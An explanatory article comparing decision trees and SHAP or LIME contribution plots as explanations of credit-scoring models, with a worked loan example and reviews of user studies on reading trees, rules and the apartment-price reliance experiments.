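# Decision trees, plots and trust: how the form of an explanation affects people who judge credit decisions

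## One loan decision explained by a tree and by a plot

Credit scoring uses recorded facts about a loan applicant to predict how likely that person is to fall behind on repayments. Lenders long based their scores on a few facts, such as income, employment and past repayments. Many can now also use transaction records and other digital traces, and machine learning lets them fit a model to hundreds of such facts at once. Each fact that a model can use, such as income or the share of available credit in use, is called a feature. The model estimates the risk of default from the features, and the lender uses that estimate to produce a recommendation to lend or refuse.

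A credit officer often makes the final decision and may follow the model's recommendation or override it. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and found that a human adviser usually acted as an intermediary between the consumer credit model and the customer. At one of the banks, a simple model marked mortgages with traffic-light colours for the staff who handled them. The bank chose not to show those staff how the model worked in detail because it feared that someone would game it.

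A model can misjudge an applicant, and unless an employee can notice and correct the mistake, the lender loses money on a bad loan or turns away a good customer. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that EU consumer credit law also entitles applicants to ask for a human review of an automated assessment and a clear explanation of it. Employees can hardly provide either if they cannot question the score.

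To question a recommendation, the officer needs some explanation of where it came from. This may be a decision tree, which is a model made of a sequence of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each path, or a contribution plot, which is a chart showing each feature's share of one prediction. The two can look quite different even when they describe the same decision by the same model. The example of a small invented lender shows why.

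### Following the tree

The lender's model has two features. One is whether the applicant has a debt collection account, meaning a record that a creditor has passed an unpaid debt to a collector. The other is whether the applicant's credit use is high or low. The whole model fits into three decision rules, that is, if-then statements, each of which is one path through the tree:

- If there is a collection account, the risk of default is 40%.
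- If there is no collection account and credit use is high, the risk is 20%.
- If there is no collection account and credit use is low, the risk is 4%.

An applicant has a collection account and low credit use. The officer starts at the top of the tree, answers yes to the question about the account, and reaches 40%. The path ends there and includes no question about credit use.

Real trees can be nearly as short. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022), which uses data on short-term loans in the UK, gives a two-question tree as an example. The lender refuses anyone who has held their current job for five years or less, then refuses anyone who has ever defaulted, and lends to the rest.

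### The same decision as a contribution plot

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known method for drawing contribution plots. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

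We therefore need to calculate the average risk first. Suppose that a quarter of all applicants have a collection account, that half have high credit use, and that the two are independent. Applicants without an account then have an average risk of 12%, halfway between 20% and 4%. The average over all applicants is a quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 12%, or 10% + 9% = 19%. Our applicant's risk is 40%, so the plot shows how the 21-percentage-point difference from the average is distributed.

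The next step is to ask what the average risk would be for somebody about whom the lender knew only part of the applicant's record. There are four cases:

- With nothing known, it is 19%.
- With only the collection account known, it is 40%, because everyone with an account gets 40%.
- With only the low credit use known, it is 13%: a quarter of such people have an account and get 40%, the other three quarters get 4%, and 10 + 3 = 13.
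- With both known, it is 40%.

We then add the facts one at a time and record how far each moves the average. This amount depends on the order in which we add them, so a fact's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order.

| Order in which the facts come in | Change due to the account | Change due to low credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Account first, then credit use | from 19 to 40: +21 | from 40 to 40: 0 |
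| Credit use first, then account | from 13 to 40: +27 | from 19 to 13: −6 |
| Average of the two orders | +24 | −3 |

The plot starts at 19%. One bar goes up 24 points for the collection account, another goes down 3 points for low credit use, and the plot ends at 40%. Together, the bars must equal the difference between the start and end values, which is 21 points here.

The same method works with more features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the general formula. If there are M features, and f(S) is the average prediction when the lender knows only the features in S, feature i receives the sum, over every set S of the other features, of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i added) − f(S)]. With two features, the weight in front of the bracket is always one half, and the formula gives the calculation in the table above.

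### Why the plot gives credit where the path gives none

The bar of −3 looks like a mistake because the plot shows this applicant's credit use as a point in her favour, although the tree reached its decision without it.

SHAP correctly shows that low credit use lowers this applicant's estimated risk by 3 points, because it averages two situations. Before the collection account is known, low use lowers the estimate, since most people have no such account and for them low use means a risk of 4% instead of 20%. Once the account is known, low use changes nothing. An applicant with an account and high credit use follows the same path through the tree to the same 40%, but gets a different plot, with +18 for the account and +3 for credit use.

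The path shows how the model got to 40% for this applicant. The plot divides the difference between her risk and the average applicant's among the facts about her, without putting any fact first. Both are correct, but a reader can go wrong by taking the plot to show the path, or to show what would happen if something changed. A sensitivity plot shows how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. For our applicant, it would be flat for credit use, because her risk stays at 40% whether she uses all her credit or none of it. Removing the collection account would lower her risk from 40% to 4%, a drop of 36 points, whereas the SHAP bar for that account shows 24. Bauer and colleagues warn that a positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score.

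A plot could credit only the features on the path. Lundberg and colleagues discuss a method that does this, but they reject it because it can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. The method assigns to each question the change in the average prediction at that step. Our applicant would get +21 for the account and nothing for credit use, which seems to be what the officer wanted. In the example Lundberg and colleagues give, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for a patient who has both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first, and the path method gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. They then alter the model so that cough adds 10 points of risk whether or not the patient has a fever. Cough now matters more, so the tree splits on it first, and the path method therefore gives it only 25 points. SHAP gives cough 30 points in the original model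 and 35 in the altered one.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original tree to 34 online volunteers and asked them to divide the patient's 60 points above the average. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's result. This is only limited support for SHAP, because the patient's path ran through both symptoms. The volunteers never had to say whether a feature off the path deserves any credit, which is the awkward case for a loan officer.

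LIME, the other method behind many contribution plots, generates variations on the applicant, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the variations most like the applicant more heavily. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes the product as a very simple model that mimics the original in a small neighbourhood of the case. The size of that neighbourhood affects the explanation. Our invented lender can only meet four kinds of applicant, so we can do the fit by hand. If all four count equally, having an account is worth 28 points and high credit use is worth 8. If we count only those who differ from our applicant in at most one feature, the account is worth 36 and credit use 0. Unlike SHAP's bars, LIME's are not guaranteed to add up to the gap between prediction and average, as *Generating Counterfactual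 and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes.

### What the officer can check

The officer can use the tree to check nearly everything about how the prediction was made. She can compare the answer at each question with the file, confirm that the path leads to the stated prediction, and follow other branches to try out other applicants. People do make mistakes when they read trees, but the page has the information needed to catch them. If she thinks to look, she can also see that the branch with the collection account has no questions about credit use, income or the size of the unpaid debt. She can't tell from the tree whether 40% was the right number for people on that branch, because she would need the lender's records of past loans to check it.

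With the plot, she can check that the facts beside the bars match the file and that the bars add up. In an example from Bauer and colleagues with a typical number of bars, a model's average score is 650 and Alice's is 720. High income brings +30, no late payments +25, a low ratio of debt to income +20, a long credit history +10, a recently opened account −10 and high credit use −5, which add up to the difference of 70. She cannot easily check whether income should have received 30 rather than 15, because six features have 64 subsets and each bar is a weighted average over them. A computer can calculate exact values quickly when the model consists of trees; Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds for a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features. For other kinds of model, exact values usually take too much computation, and according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022)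 the general approximations assume that features are independent of one another. The invented example made the same assumption for convenience, but among real borrowers unpaid debts and high credit use probably go together.

The bars also depend on which group of people supplies the average, and the plot does not show this choice. Suppose the lender uses a riskier group, in which half the people have a collection account rather than a quarter. The average rises to 26%, and our applicant's bars shrink to +16 and −2, although neither she nor the tree has changed. Bauer and colleagues observe that a lender could choose the group to make a sensitive feature look unimportant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more generally that whoever supplies the explanation can shape it in many ways without detection, and that an outsider can at best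 test whether the explanation and the decision are consistent. The officer is an insider, so outright manipulation may not be her main worry, but she still has to trust the heights of the bars.

All of this assumes that the tree *is* the model. SHAP and LIME produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has been built, and a tree can also be an explanation of this kind. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses the term surrogate model for a second, usually readable model that approximates a more complex one. A surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to do this. If the lender's real model combined hundreds of trees, and the three rules above were only a surrogate, the officer could still follow the path to 40% and would feel just as well informed, but she would have checked only the surrogate. The real model might put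 this applicant at 22% because the unpaid debt was small and old, or it might reach 40% for reasons that appear nowhere in the surrogate. A surrogate tree looks exactly like a tree that makes the decisions, and the officer has to trust that it matches the real model, just as she would with a plot.

### The case for readable models and the case for accurate ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders and courts should not put themselves in this position. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even when the outputs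 agree, the explanation may use different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to it that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

She also makes three practical complaints. When something goes wrong, the user of an explained black box has two models to troubleshoot. An officer who knows something that isn't in the database cannot tell how far it should move the score, because she cannot see whether the model has already allowed for it. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so at an error rate of 1% per entry, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

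These drawbacks might be acceptable if opaque models predicted much better. Rudin argues that they generally don't when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit data mostly do. A finite dataset usually allows many models of about the same accuracy, she reasons, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a readable one. Her best evidence about lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it, and Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data. Her own group won a prize with a readable model, but it was an additive model, which sums separate scores for the features, rather than a tree. She also criticizes ordinary tree-building methods, which she says may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. Her argument therefore supports decision trees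 only when they are small enough to read.

Defenders of complex models object that a small tree lumps different borrowers together. Lundberg and Lee assumed that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. According to Bauer and colleagues, simple credit models sort people so coarsely that borrowers with very different risks get similar scores, which often hurts the self-employed, the young and recent migrants, whose thin files contain little that a simple model can use. Our tree treats everyone with a collection account alike, whether the debt was a disputed phone bill or a year of missed loan payments. A more complex model could separate these cases, and a post-hoc explanation would then give some insight into a model that the lender has good reason to keep.

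Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on them. The paper judges an explanation by whether it helps a user predict what the model will do, overrule it at the right moments and justify the resulting decision. It cites an experiment in which radiologists who saw highlighted regions of a chest X-ray were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

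This probably does not carry over fully to a loan file. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung and judge whether there is a lesion. A loan officer who sees a bar of +24 beside the words "collection account" is looking at a fact she already had, with nothing further to inspect. Rudin's argument about the 10% does not quite fit SHAP either, because the SHAP values in the worked example are exact and the plot still fails to show the path through the tree. Her better objection is that many so-called explanations are summaries of how predictions relate to features, and that people would be less misled if researchers called them that.

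The disagreement about accuracy is empirical, and one competition does not settle it, particularly for lenders with data much richer than FICO's. One of the Dutch banks reported fewer defaults after adding a model trained on transaction data to its traditional system. But the bank changed the data and the model at the same time, and the interviewees described the models then in use as fairly simple. The choice is also less stark than either side suggests, because the two approaches can be combined. Gadzinski and Castello begin with a short tree, use plots from neural networks to find interactions that the tree has missed, and let a person decide which new branches to add, at most one per question. They report a significant gain in accuracy from a tree that is still readable.

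### What it would mean for an explanation to work

A lender choosing between the two displays by experiment could measure stated trust, comprehension, or how many of the model's mistakes people catch. Stated trust is what people say about the model's accuracy and their willingness to depend on it. Comprehension is how well they answer questions about what the model did or would do, such as "Would this applicant's risk change if her credit use rose?" A display that improves one of these measures may not improve the others. With the invented applicant, one officer may find the plot reassuring because it seems to cover both sides of the case, yet answer the question about credit use wrongly. Another may understand the tree perfectly, approve of its logic, and wrongly refuse the loan by following it.

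Stated trust is the easiest of the three to collect and the least informative about how people act. Hatherley and colleagues, though they defend post-hoc explanations, mention a finding that explanations with no content can produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats the difference between what users report and how they behave in tests as the key to the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations. Reliance, the behavioural counterpart of stated trust, is how far people's decisions follow the model's output. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong.

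Low reliance doesn't prove good judgement either. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who never overrides them makes 90 correct decisions. A second officer who overrides 20, correcting 6 of the 10 errors but reversing 14 good recommendations, makes only 82. The second officer would still look better if researchers reported only the errors caught.

The kind of mistake the model makes also matters. A data error is a wrong decision caused by incorrect facts in the model's data, and a logic error is one caused by the way the model weighs or ignores correct facts. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, built a decision tree from real credit files and constructed cases of both kinds. In one data error, the model's data included a collection account that the applicant had never had.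 In one logic error, the tree refused someone solely because of a collection account, ignoring an income of £180,000 and credit use of 11%, and the researchers classed the refusal as a misprediction. Participants missed logic errors like this one more often than they missed the false record.

Either error could have affected our applicant. If the collection account belongs to a stranger with the same name, both displays show the officer the account, and checking the file will reveal the mistake. If the account is hers and the problem is that the model ignored everything else, the tree at least shows that the path stops after one question. The plot shows a bar of −3 for low credit use, which an officer could easily take to mean that the model had taken it into account.

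## How well people read trees, tables and rules

A tree can help an officer catch a model's oversight only if she reads it correctly. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) found relatively few experiments on the readability of trees and if-then rules, although these have long been considered the most readable kinds of model.

### Tables against trees

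Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared trees and rules with decision tables, which set out the same logic as a grid. The invented lender's model would look like this:

| Collection account | Credit use | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High or low | 40% |
| No | High | 20% |
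| No | Low | 4% |

Every applicant fits exactly one row. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a general statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. For our lender, a general statement might be "nobody with low credit use has a risk above 20%", which is false because of the people with collection accounts.

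Huysmans and colleagues measured accuracy, answering time and confidence, and the results favoured the tables over the trees and the rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, report that the study was set in credit scoring and that people were more accurate with the tables and preferred them.

The layout may explain much of this. A table keeps each feature in one column, so a reader can check a statement about credit use by running down that column. In a tree, the same feature may appear in several branches at different heights, and the reader has to check them all. A later experiment on the layout of rules, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), supports this explanation. Aligning the features across rules greatly reduced reading time, replacing symbols with small graphics reduced it less, and neither made people less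 accurate. But tables grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, so a table stays short only if most of its rows can merge, as two of them did above.

Other studies favor trees. *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992) found that people preferred trees to tables, according to Narayanan and colleagues. In a Slovenian experiment, *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, participants rated trees clearly above tables, three-dimensional graphs and lists of weights as displays of the same expert system. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. Much of this evidence is ratings and preferences, whereas Huysmans and colleagues also counted correct answers. I would therefore give their result more weight,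 but their participants were beginners, and a few hours of practice might well change the result.

Rules may also have done badly because of how they were presented rather than because of their logic. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which found no consensus that trees are the best display, points out that the earlier studies all showed rules as plain text.

### What makes a tree hard to read

Piltaver and colleagues left the contest between formats aside and varied the tree itself. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves, which are the end points that hold the predictions. Each question had two to four possible answers. The 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and computing students in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 of them completed every task. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

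| Task | What the respondent had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to land in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find the unusual property that some members of a class have, such as being a flightless bird | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

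These people found it easy to follow one case down a small tree, which is much like what an officer does when she checks how the model reached 40%. Telling an applicant what she would have to change to get the loan is closer to the explain task, on which the data-mining experts got 96% right and the students 83%. The discover task is perhaps closest to looking for a strange rule in a lender's model, because the reader does not know beforehand which branch to inspect. The experts got 89% of those questions right and the students 64%.

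Answering time and perceived difficulty depended more on how far down the tree the reader had to go than on the number of leaves or the number of answers per question. Trees of the same size can differ in this distance. With eight leaves and yes-or-no questions, a balanced tree needs three questions per case, while the most lopsided tree needs up to seven. In the classify task, a longer path significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but had no effect on accuracy. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall as the path grew, but the decline was not statistically significant.

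People also answered more slowly when a tree had more leaves, mainly when the question they were asked was not trivial. Over 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. The effect of the number of answers per question in the tree was less clear. Most people had a definite preference between a tree of yes-or-no questions and a shallower one with three answers per question, but they split evenly over which was better. Total depth made little difference among trees with the same number of leaves.

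Respondents took longer and made more mistakes when checking a negated statement than a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than the tree's path length, leaves or branching. This is a problem for credit rules, which are full of conditions such as "no collection account". Respondents also found trees much harder to understand as plain text than as diagrams, and harder when the features had meaningless names.

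These scores are probably too high for a lender to rely on. The respondents all worked or studied in computing, and they knew from school that most birds fly. An officer has no such knowledge of which branch should have a risk of 20% and which 4%. Almost all the animals' features were yes-or-no facts, whereas credit data are mostly amounts and ratios with thresholds. Piltaver and colleagues suggest repeating the work on data such as bank loans.

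All their respondents had the tree in front of them. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), which tested ways of summarizing database results, also asked people to work from memory. On one measure of accuracy, participants did well with patterns from a decision tree while they could see them, but much worse from memory. Of the 16 participants, 14 preferred the rival format, which came from the researchers who ran the test. An officer who handles many files a day might want to stop consulting the tree, but the drop in accuracy from memory is some reason to keep it on the screen.

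### Longer rules and new concepts

Rules place similar demands on the reader. Narayanan and colleagues asked people to check whether a given output followed from a decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules. To prevent participants from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers invented aliens, each with its own tastes in food and responses to medicine. A participant might read that an alien wants vegetables when it is sad and that rain at the weekend makes it sad, and then judge whether a recommended meal fits.

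The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 6 or 10 lines), the length of each conclusion, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules introduced (1 to 5). "Sad" is a new concept in the example because one rule defines it and another uses it. Almost every addition slowed people down, but extra lines and extra concepts did so far more than repeated conditions.

Participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simpler lines that depended on each other, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected a named concept to save time compared with writing out its definition wherever it applied. A lender might define "stretched" as "high credit use or a recent missed payment" and then refer to stretched applicants throughout its rules. Readers then have to go back to the definition at each use, even though the rules look tidier. If a concept appears only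 once or twice, the lender would probably do better to write out the condition.

Ordered rules can be harder to read for a similar reason. The third rule in an ordered list applies only if the first two did not, so the reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from independent rules than from an ordered list.

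Verifying an output tests comprehension only in a narrow sense. Someone can do it perfectly and never ask whether the rules are any good.

### What readers add to a tree

People also draw conclusions that the display does not support. The fever-and-cough study by Lundberg and colleagues contains a small hint of this. Some of the 34 volunteers split the points equally between the two symptoms, a smaller group gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and even fewer gave more to cough. The tree gave the high risk only when both symptoms were present, so its logic did not make fever count for more. The volunteers who favoured fever may have taken its place at the top as a sign of importance.

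Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this kind of over-reading directly. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed each of them explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease. For 99 participants the model was a decision tree, and for the other 101 it was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

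- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights;
- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two features varied, which is a sensitivity plot with a second feature added;
- a sentence naming a change that would have reversed one person's result.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the tree diagram, for example, participants could work out whether raising someone's blood pressure to 130 would change the prediction. According to the researchers, they could not infer whether blood pressure had the most impact on that prediction.

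When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were correct with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. These figures combine results for both models, so the 50% does not measure decision trees alone, but it is still low for a display that shows the whole model.

Participants did worse at noticing what was missing from an explanation. Even with the one-sentence explanation, where they did best, only 39% of answers correctly identified the open statement as impossible to infer. The bar chart and the map, which were easier to understand, were also more misleading. People who misread the bar chart or the model were more confident than those who saw its limits. Participants also noticed the limits less often when the model was a tree than when it was a logistic regression, perhaps because a tree's simplicity makes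 it seem complete.

Some of these mistakes may be partly due to the wording. "Most impact" can mean several things. For the invented applicant, the collection account was worth 24 points by SHAP, 21 by the path method and 36 if she got rid of it. A participant who picked the feature at the top of the tree may have been using a sensible definition of importance that differed from the researchers'. Another open statement was that a higher body mass index and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart didn't show the direction of either feature's effect, but many people would agree with the statement from general knowledge. Relying on general knowledge is still a problem in a credit office, where an officer could assume that the model treats income the way she would.

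Xuan and colleagues also discuss a study in which Bell and colleagues compared a decision tree and a linear regression with a black-box model on public policy problems. The black box could be as explainable to users as the two readable models, possibly because the readable models gave people too much information at once. Bell and colleagues also saw people treat the feature at the top of a tree as the most important.

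The explanations in Xuan and colleagues' experiment were all accurate, but people can trust a readable summary even when it misdescribes the model.

### How large a readable tree can be

None of these experiments found a size at which people suddenly lose track of a tree. Piltaver and colleagues stopped at 11 leaves, partly to keep the text legible, and on average respondents rated every tree as easier than "difficult to comprehend". They stayed accurate when following a single case through up to seven questions. Narayanan and colleagues tested rule sets of up to 10 lines, and people were already answering more slowly as the sets grew. The evidence therefore supports using trees of up to about ten leaves to follow one applicant, at least among readers with some technical training. The trees with 200 conditions that Rudin complains about are far larger than any tested here.

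The limit is lower for someone who has to review the whole tree. The discover task used trees with 3 to 11 leaves, and the students still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

The number of leaves was the best simple guide to how hard people found a tree, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 trees that respondents rated. But a leaf counts the same whether half of applicants reach it or one in a thousand does. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives more weight to leaves that more cases reach. For each leaf, they add up the number of possible answers at each question on the path to it and multiply the total by the share of cases that end there. They then sum the results for all the leaves. A quarter of the invented lender's applicants face one yes-or-no question and three quarters face two, so the score is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 4 = 3.5. The measure's correlation with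 the ratings was 0.94, no better than counting leaves on these small trees, but it might be more useful for larger ones. A tree with 30 leaves could be easy to use on most files if nine applicants in ten reached a prediction within two questions, but anyone who had to approve the tree would still have 30 paths to read.

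## Clear models and missed mistakes in the apartment price experiments

A person who can work out what a model will predict may still accept a prediction that makes no sense. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this with apartment prices instead of loans. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants in the US estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most had the help of a model, but only some of these people could see how it worked. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, and several turned out to be wrong.

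### One prediction, four displays

The model was a linear regression, and its simpler version had two features. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. A 1,000-square-foot apartment with one bathroom therefore came to $1,090,000. The longer version kept these weights and added six more features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

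The researchers showed each version either as a clear model, with its weights on the screen, or as a black box, with arrows running from the features it used into a box labelled "model". In the first experiment, four groups each saw one of these displays and a fifth saw no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the two versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the model looked.

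The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group, who each received a flat $2.50. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The researchers took three measurements from these answers:

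- Simulation error is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at that prediction. It measures one kind of comprehension.
- Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price. A small deviation means high reliance.
- Prediction error is the gap between the participant's own estimate and the actual price.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would correct the model's mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices small apartments that have several. Apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version predicted $1,190,000. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers counted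 a large deviation from the model's prediction on these apartments as a correction, whether or not the participant understood the mistake.

### Better comprehension without better decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
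| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at guessing the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Showing the formula therefore helped people understand the model only when the formula was short.

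The researchers had expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black box with eight features. On average, participants' estimates differed from the model's by $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.5). Relying more on the model would have helped on these apartments, because the two-feature formula alone missed the actual prices by about $178,000 on average, less than any group of participants. Still, every group with a model did much better than the group without one.

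People with the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely.

The group with the clear two-feature model priced apartment 12 at $1.48 million on average, barely below the model's rounded $1.5 million. Across both versions, people with a clear model stayed significantly closer to the model's absurd price than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The statistical tables in the preprint imply a small average difference of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

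The results for apartment 11 are harder to interpret. The four groups' estimates deviated from the model's prediction by similar amounts, yet people with a clear model were further from the actual price than people with a black box (p < 0.001). People with no model estimated the price of this apartment more accurately than people with one.

New York prices might have confused participants from elsewhere, so for the second experiment the researchers divided them by ten to match typical American prices and recruited 750 new people. The main results were the same. The group with the clear two-feature model again guessed the model's output best, with an average error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the other groups. It still relied on the model no more than they did. For apartment 12, its average price was $146,000, while the model predicted $150,000. Relative to the price, the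 overall difference between clear models and black boxes was about a third of a standard deviation, nearly twice as large as before. The difference in stated confidence was no longer significant.

### Pricing the apartment before seeing the model

Deviation is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who ends up close to the model may have followed it or may have had the same price in mind all along. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants therefore priced all twelve apartments before seeing the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the model's prediction. A participant who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and ends at $1,150,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so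 the weight of advice is 0.5.

This measure also showed no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.2). A fifth group saw the black box's predictions labelled as a human expert's and followed them no more closely. In the comparison across all four displays, seeing the weights made people deviate slightly more from the model on ordinary apartments in the first experiment, according to the tables in the preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In the third, judging by the signs of the reported tests, it made them follow the model slightly more. Because the effect changed direction, it would be hard to base a general claim about transparency and reliance on it.

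Surprisingly, people with a clear model now corrected the absurd prices for the trap apartments about as well as people with a black box. They may have looked at each apartment more carefully because they had priced it themselves. But the third experiment also dropped the step of guessing the model's output, shortened the practice to three apartments and reminded people of their own first estimate when they made their last one. Any of these changes might have affected the result.

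A small trial run gave another reason to ask for all the estimates in advance. In it, participants priced one apartment, saw the model, revised their price and went on to the next. People with the clear two-feature model soon began to make first estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the weights and were applying them. A loan officer who works with a simple scoring rule could do the same, and her own view of the next file would then be a poor check on the model.

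### A warning about the bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why clear models had made people worse at correcting mistakes. One was information overload, meaning that the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment and people missed its odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who understood the two-feature formula had guessed the inflated price fairly accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

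The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and with it this source of anchoring. Its 800 new participants all used the two-feature version, half as a clear model and half as a black box. The trap apartments were apartment 12 and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,140,000. For these two apartments, half of each group also saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

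Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with the black box, by a little over a third of a standard deviation for each apartment, based on the test statistics. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly for either apartment. The message also helped people correct the model in general, by about a third of a standard deviation.

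### Whether people had too much to read

The researchers take this as support for the overload explanation, and some of the earlier results fit it. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear eight-feature model, which showed the most numbers, were the worst at guessing its output, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates. The differences in accuracy were small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment.

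Having too many numbers to read explains the results for the trap apartments less well. The eight-feature formula should then have done the most harm, but people with the two-feature formula stayed closest to the model on apartment 12. Anchoring can explain that in the first two experiments but not in the fourth, where nobody had guessed the model's output and a formula with two weights still made people worse at correcting it.

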